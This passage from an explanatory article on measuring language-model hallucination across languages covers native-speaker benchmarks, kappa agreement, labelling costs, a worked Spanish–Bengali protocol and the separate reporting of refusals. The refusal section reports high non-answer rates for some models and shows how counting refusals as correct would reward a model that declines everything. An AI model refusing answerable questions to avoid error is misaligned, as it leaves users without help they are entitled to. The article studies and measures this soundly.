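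They also used the database to test GPT-4o on 2,000 facts. It answered wrongly 22.4 per cent of the time in English and 44.1 per cent in the least-resourced group of languages. The correct answers came from a structured database, so missing Wikipedia text can't directly explain the difference. But the researchers sampled facts separately for each language group, and if the facts differed in difficulty, that explains part of the gap.

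### Native speakers as the reference

Native speakers can use sources that software overlooks and choose subjects that no encyclopedia covers. For MSQA, they wrote the questions from sources such as French legal databases, the National Diet Library of Japan and regional forums. Each question needed one short answer that wouldn't change and a link to an authoritative source. Quality inspectors who knew the language and the culture then checked that the source supported the answer and added one or two independent sources where they could. Finally, native speakers reviewed the questions again.

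This method passes the selection test better than any that starts from one encyclopedia. Grading was also easy, since the judge only had to compare each reply with a known answer. Human annotators agreed with the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 98 per cent of 600 replies in nine languages. Agreement was lowest in Malay, at 95.5 per cent (3 disagreements in 67 replies).

But the scores don't show which languages a model is best at, because each community contributed its own questions and these weren't matched across languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese. Chen and colleagues say the Thai questions were easier on the whole, while the Japanese ones included more about early history and belief systems. They also encouraged question writers to try their questions on commercial models first, so a team that worked harder to find difficult questions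 would have lowered the scores in its language.

Human labels aren't automatically reliable either. Researchers usually have two people label the same items and calculate kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For *HalluVerse25* (2025), pairs of native speakers labelled sentences into which the researchers had inserted errors. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. A similar dataset, *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), reports an average of 0.83. In both, the annotators discussed their disagreements until they settled on one label. The kappa scores don't suggest that people agree less in languages other than English, though the datasets cover few low-resource languages.

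Kappa is a poor way to compare annotator agreement across languages when model accuracy differs between them. If two annotators agree on 95 per cent of claims and each marks half of the claims true, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.90. If they agree just as often but each marks 95 per cent true, chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and kappa is only 0.47. Annotators checking an accurate model could therefore look careless just because there were few false claims to find. Agreement within a language also doesn't show whether Bengali annotators are stricter than Spanish ones. To detect that, both teams have to label some of the same claims in translation.

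Human checking costs more than automatic labelling, but how much more depends on the task. Ul Islam and colleagues spent $4,581 on human labels in five languages, or about $900 per language, compared with $77 per language for GPT-4's labels. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual collection of claims, reports that people could label about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. It estimates that labelling the whole collection by hand would take 100 hours, and it uses labels from a GPT model instead, which cost about $50. Someone who must search for evidence in several languages will probably need closer to the 6.5 minutes per fact that Semnani and colleagues' annotators took.

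### A protocol for Spanish and Bengali

Each kind of reference has different weaknesses, so a benchmark can combine several kinds and use people to measure the remaining errors. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model makes more false statements in Bengali than in Spanish. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first has Spanish speakers choose 100 subjects and Bengali speakers choose another 100, using newspapers, reference books and archives as well as Wikipedia. A subject doesn't need a Wikipedia article in any language. The model then describes all 200 in both languages, so neither language gets an easier set. The team also reports results separately for each community's subjects, because an average might not show that a model does well only on those the Spanish speakers chose.

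For each subject, the team saves the articles from every Wikipedia edition, the Wikidata statements, and the pages it finds by searching in Spanish, Bengali and English. It uses the same file of evidence for both languages. The team records the origin of each passage so that five translations of one article don't count as five confirmations. Software translates every claim into English, and a judge that can read the whole file marks each claim as supported or unsupported.

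Before using the judge's verdicts, the team tests their consistency. It writes 200 claims in both languages and runs all 400 versions through the software. If 14 claims pass only in Spanish and 6 pass only in Bengali, the language has changed the verdict on 10 per cent of the claims and lowered Bengali scores by 4 points relative to Spanish. The team then looks for the cause, such as a translator that garbles Bengali names. It also inserts some false claims, as SWORD does, to check that the judge rejects them equally often in both languages.

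Suppose that in the main test the judge marks 80 per cent of the Spanish claims and 60 per cent of the Bengali ones as supported. A standard benchmark would report a 20-point hallucination gap. In this test, native speakers instead check random samples of 200 supported and 200 unsupported claims in each language, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They may use any source, including printed ones, and label each claim true, false, disputed (if reliable sources conflict) or unverifiable (if they find no adequate evidence either way).

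The table shows what they find.

| Sample of 200 claims | True | False | Disputed | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, supported | 194 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Spanish, unsupported | 130 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Bengali, supported | 192 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bengali, unsupported | 140 | 28 | 6 | 26 |

Sampling the two groups separately ensures that the annotators see enough false claims, most of which are among the unsupported ones. To estimate the share of all claims with a given label, the team weights each sample by the size of its group. For false claims,

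Spanish: 0.80 × 4/200 + 0.20 × 40/200 = 0.056

Bengali: 0.60 × 4/200 + 0.40 × 28/200 = 0.068

The 20-point gap in support becomes a 1.2-point gap in false claims. The standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so the data don't show that the model makes more false statements in Bengali. The true standard error is somewhat larger, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. This method doesn't need the correction formula for a judge's error rates, because people have labelled claims from the same answers that the team is scoring.

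The unverifiable claims, which make up 2.8 per cent of the Spanish claims and 6.4 per cent of the Bengali ones, leave more doubt. If every unverifiable Bengali claim were false and every Spanish one true, Bengali would be worse by 7.6 points. In the opposite case, Spanish would be worse by 1.6 points. The team should publish this range with the estimate. If the range is too wide to be useful, it is best to look harder for evidence on the Bengali claims, for example in local archives, because checking more claims with the same sources won't narrow it.

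If two people label each claim, the team needs 800 labels per language. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over two hours. At 6.5 minutes each, it takes about 87 hours and costs about $1,700 at $20 an hour, within the range Kim and colleagues paid. Many research groups could afford that for two languages, but few could for a hundred.

### Reporting refusals separately

The estimates above cover only the claims a model makes, so refusals need to be reported separately. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, while *MUCH* instructs annotators to count a refusal as correct because it introduces no hallucination. Under that rule, a model that refused every Bengali question would get a perfect score in Bengali.

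Chen and colleagues report correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers separately, and the models differ a great deal.

| Model | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 but only half as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. But for individual languages, the researchers publish only a combined score that penalises both errors and refusals. Opus 4.7 scored 58.4 in English and 11.3 in Chinese, and readers can't tell from those scores whether it gave many wrong answers in Chinese or mostly declined to answer.

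In the hypothetical test, the team would list the outcomes of all 200 requests in each language. Suppose the usable answers contain 9,000 claims in Spanish and 6,000 in Bengali.

| | Spanish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 180 | 150 |
| Refusals | 16 | 10 |
| Irrelevant or unreadable answers | 4 | 40 |
| True claims per request | 40.8 | 25.7 |
| False claims per request | 2.5 | 2.0 |

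The model refuses less often in Bengali but gives ten times as many irrelevant or unreadable answers. Someone who asks in Bengali gets slightly fewer false statements per request, but far fewer true ones. The model is less useful in Bengali, even though the test found no reliable difference in how often its claims are false.
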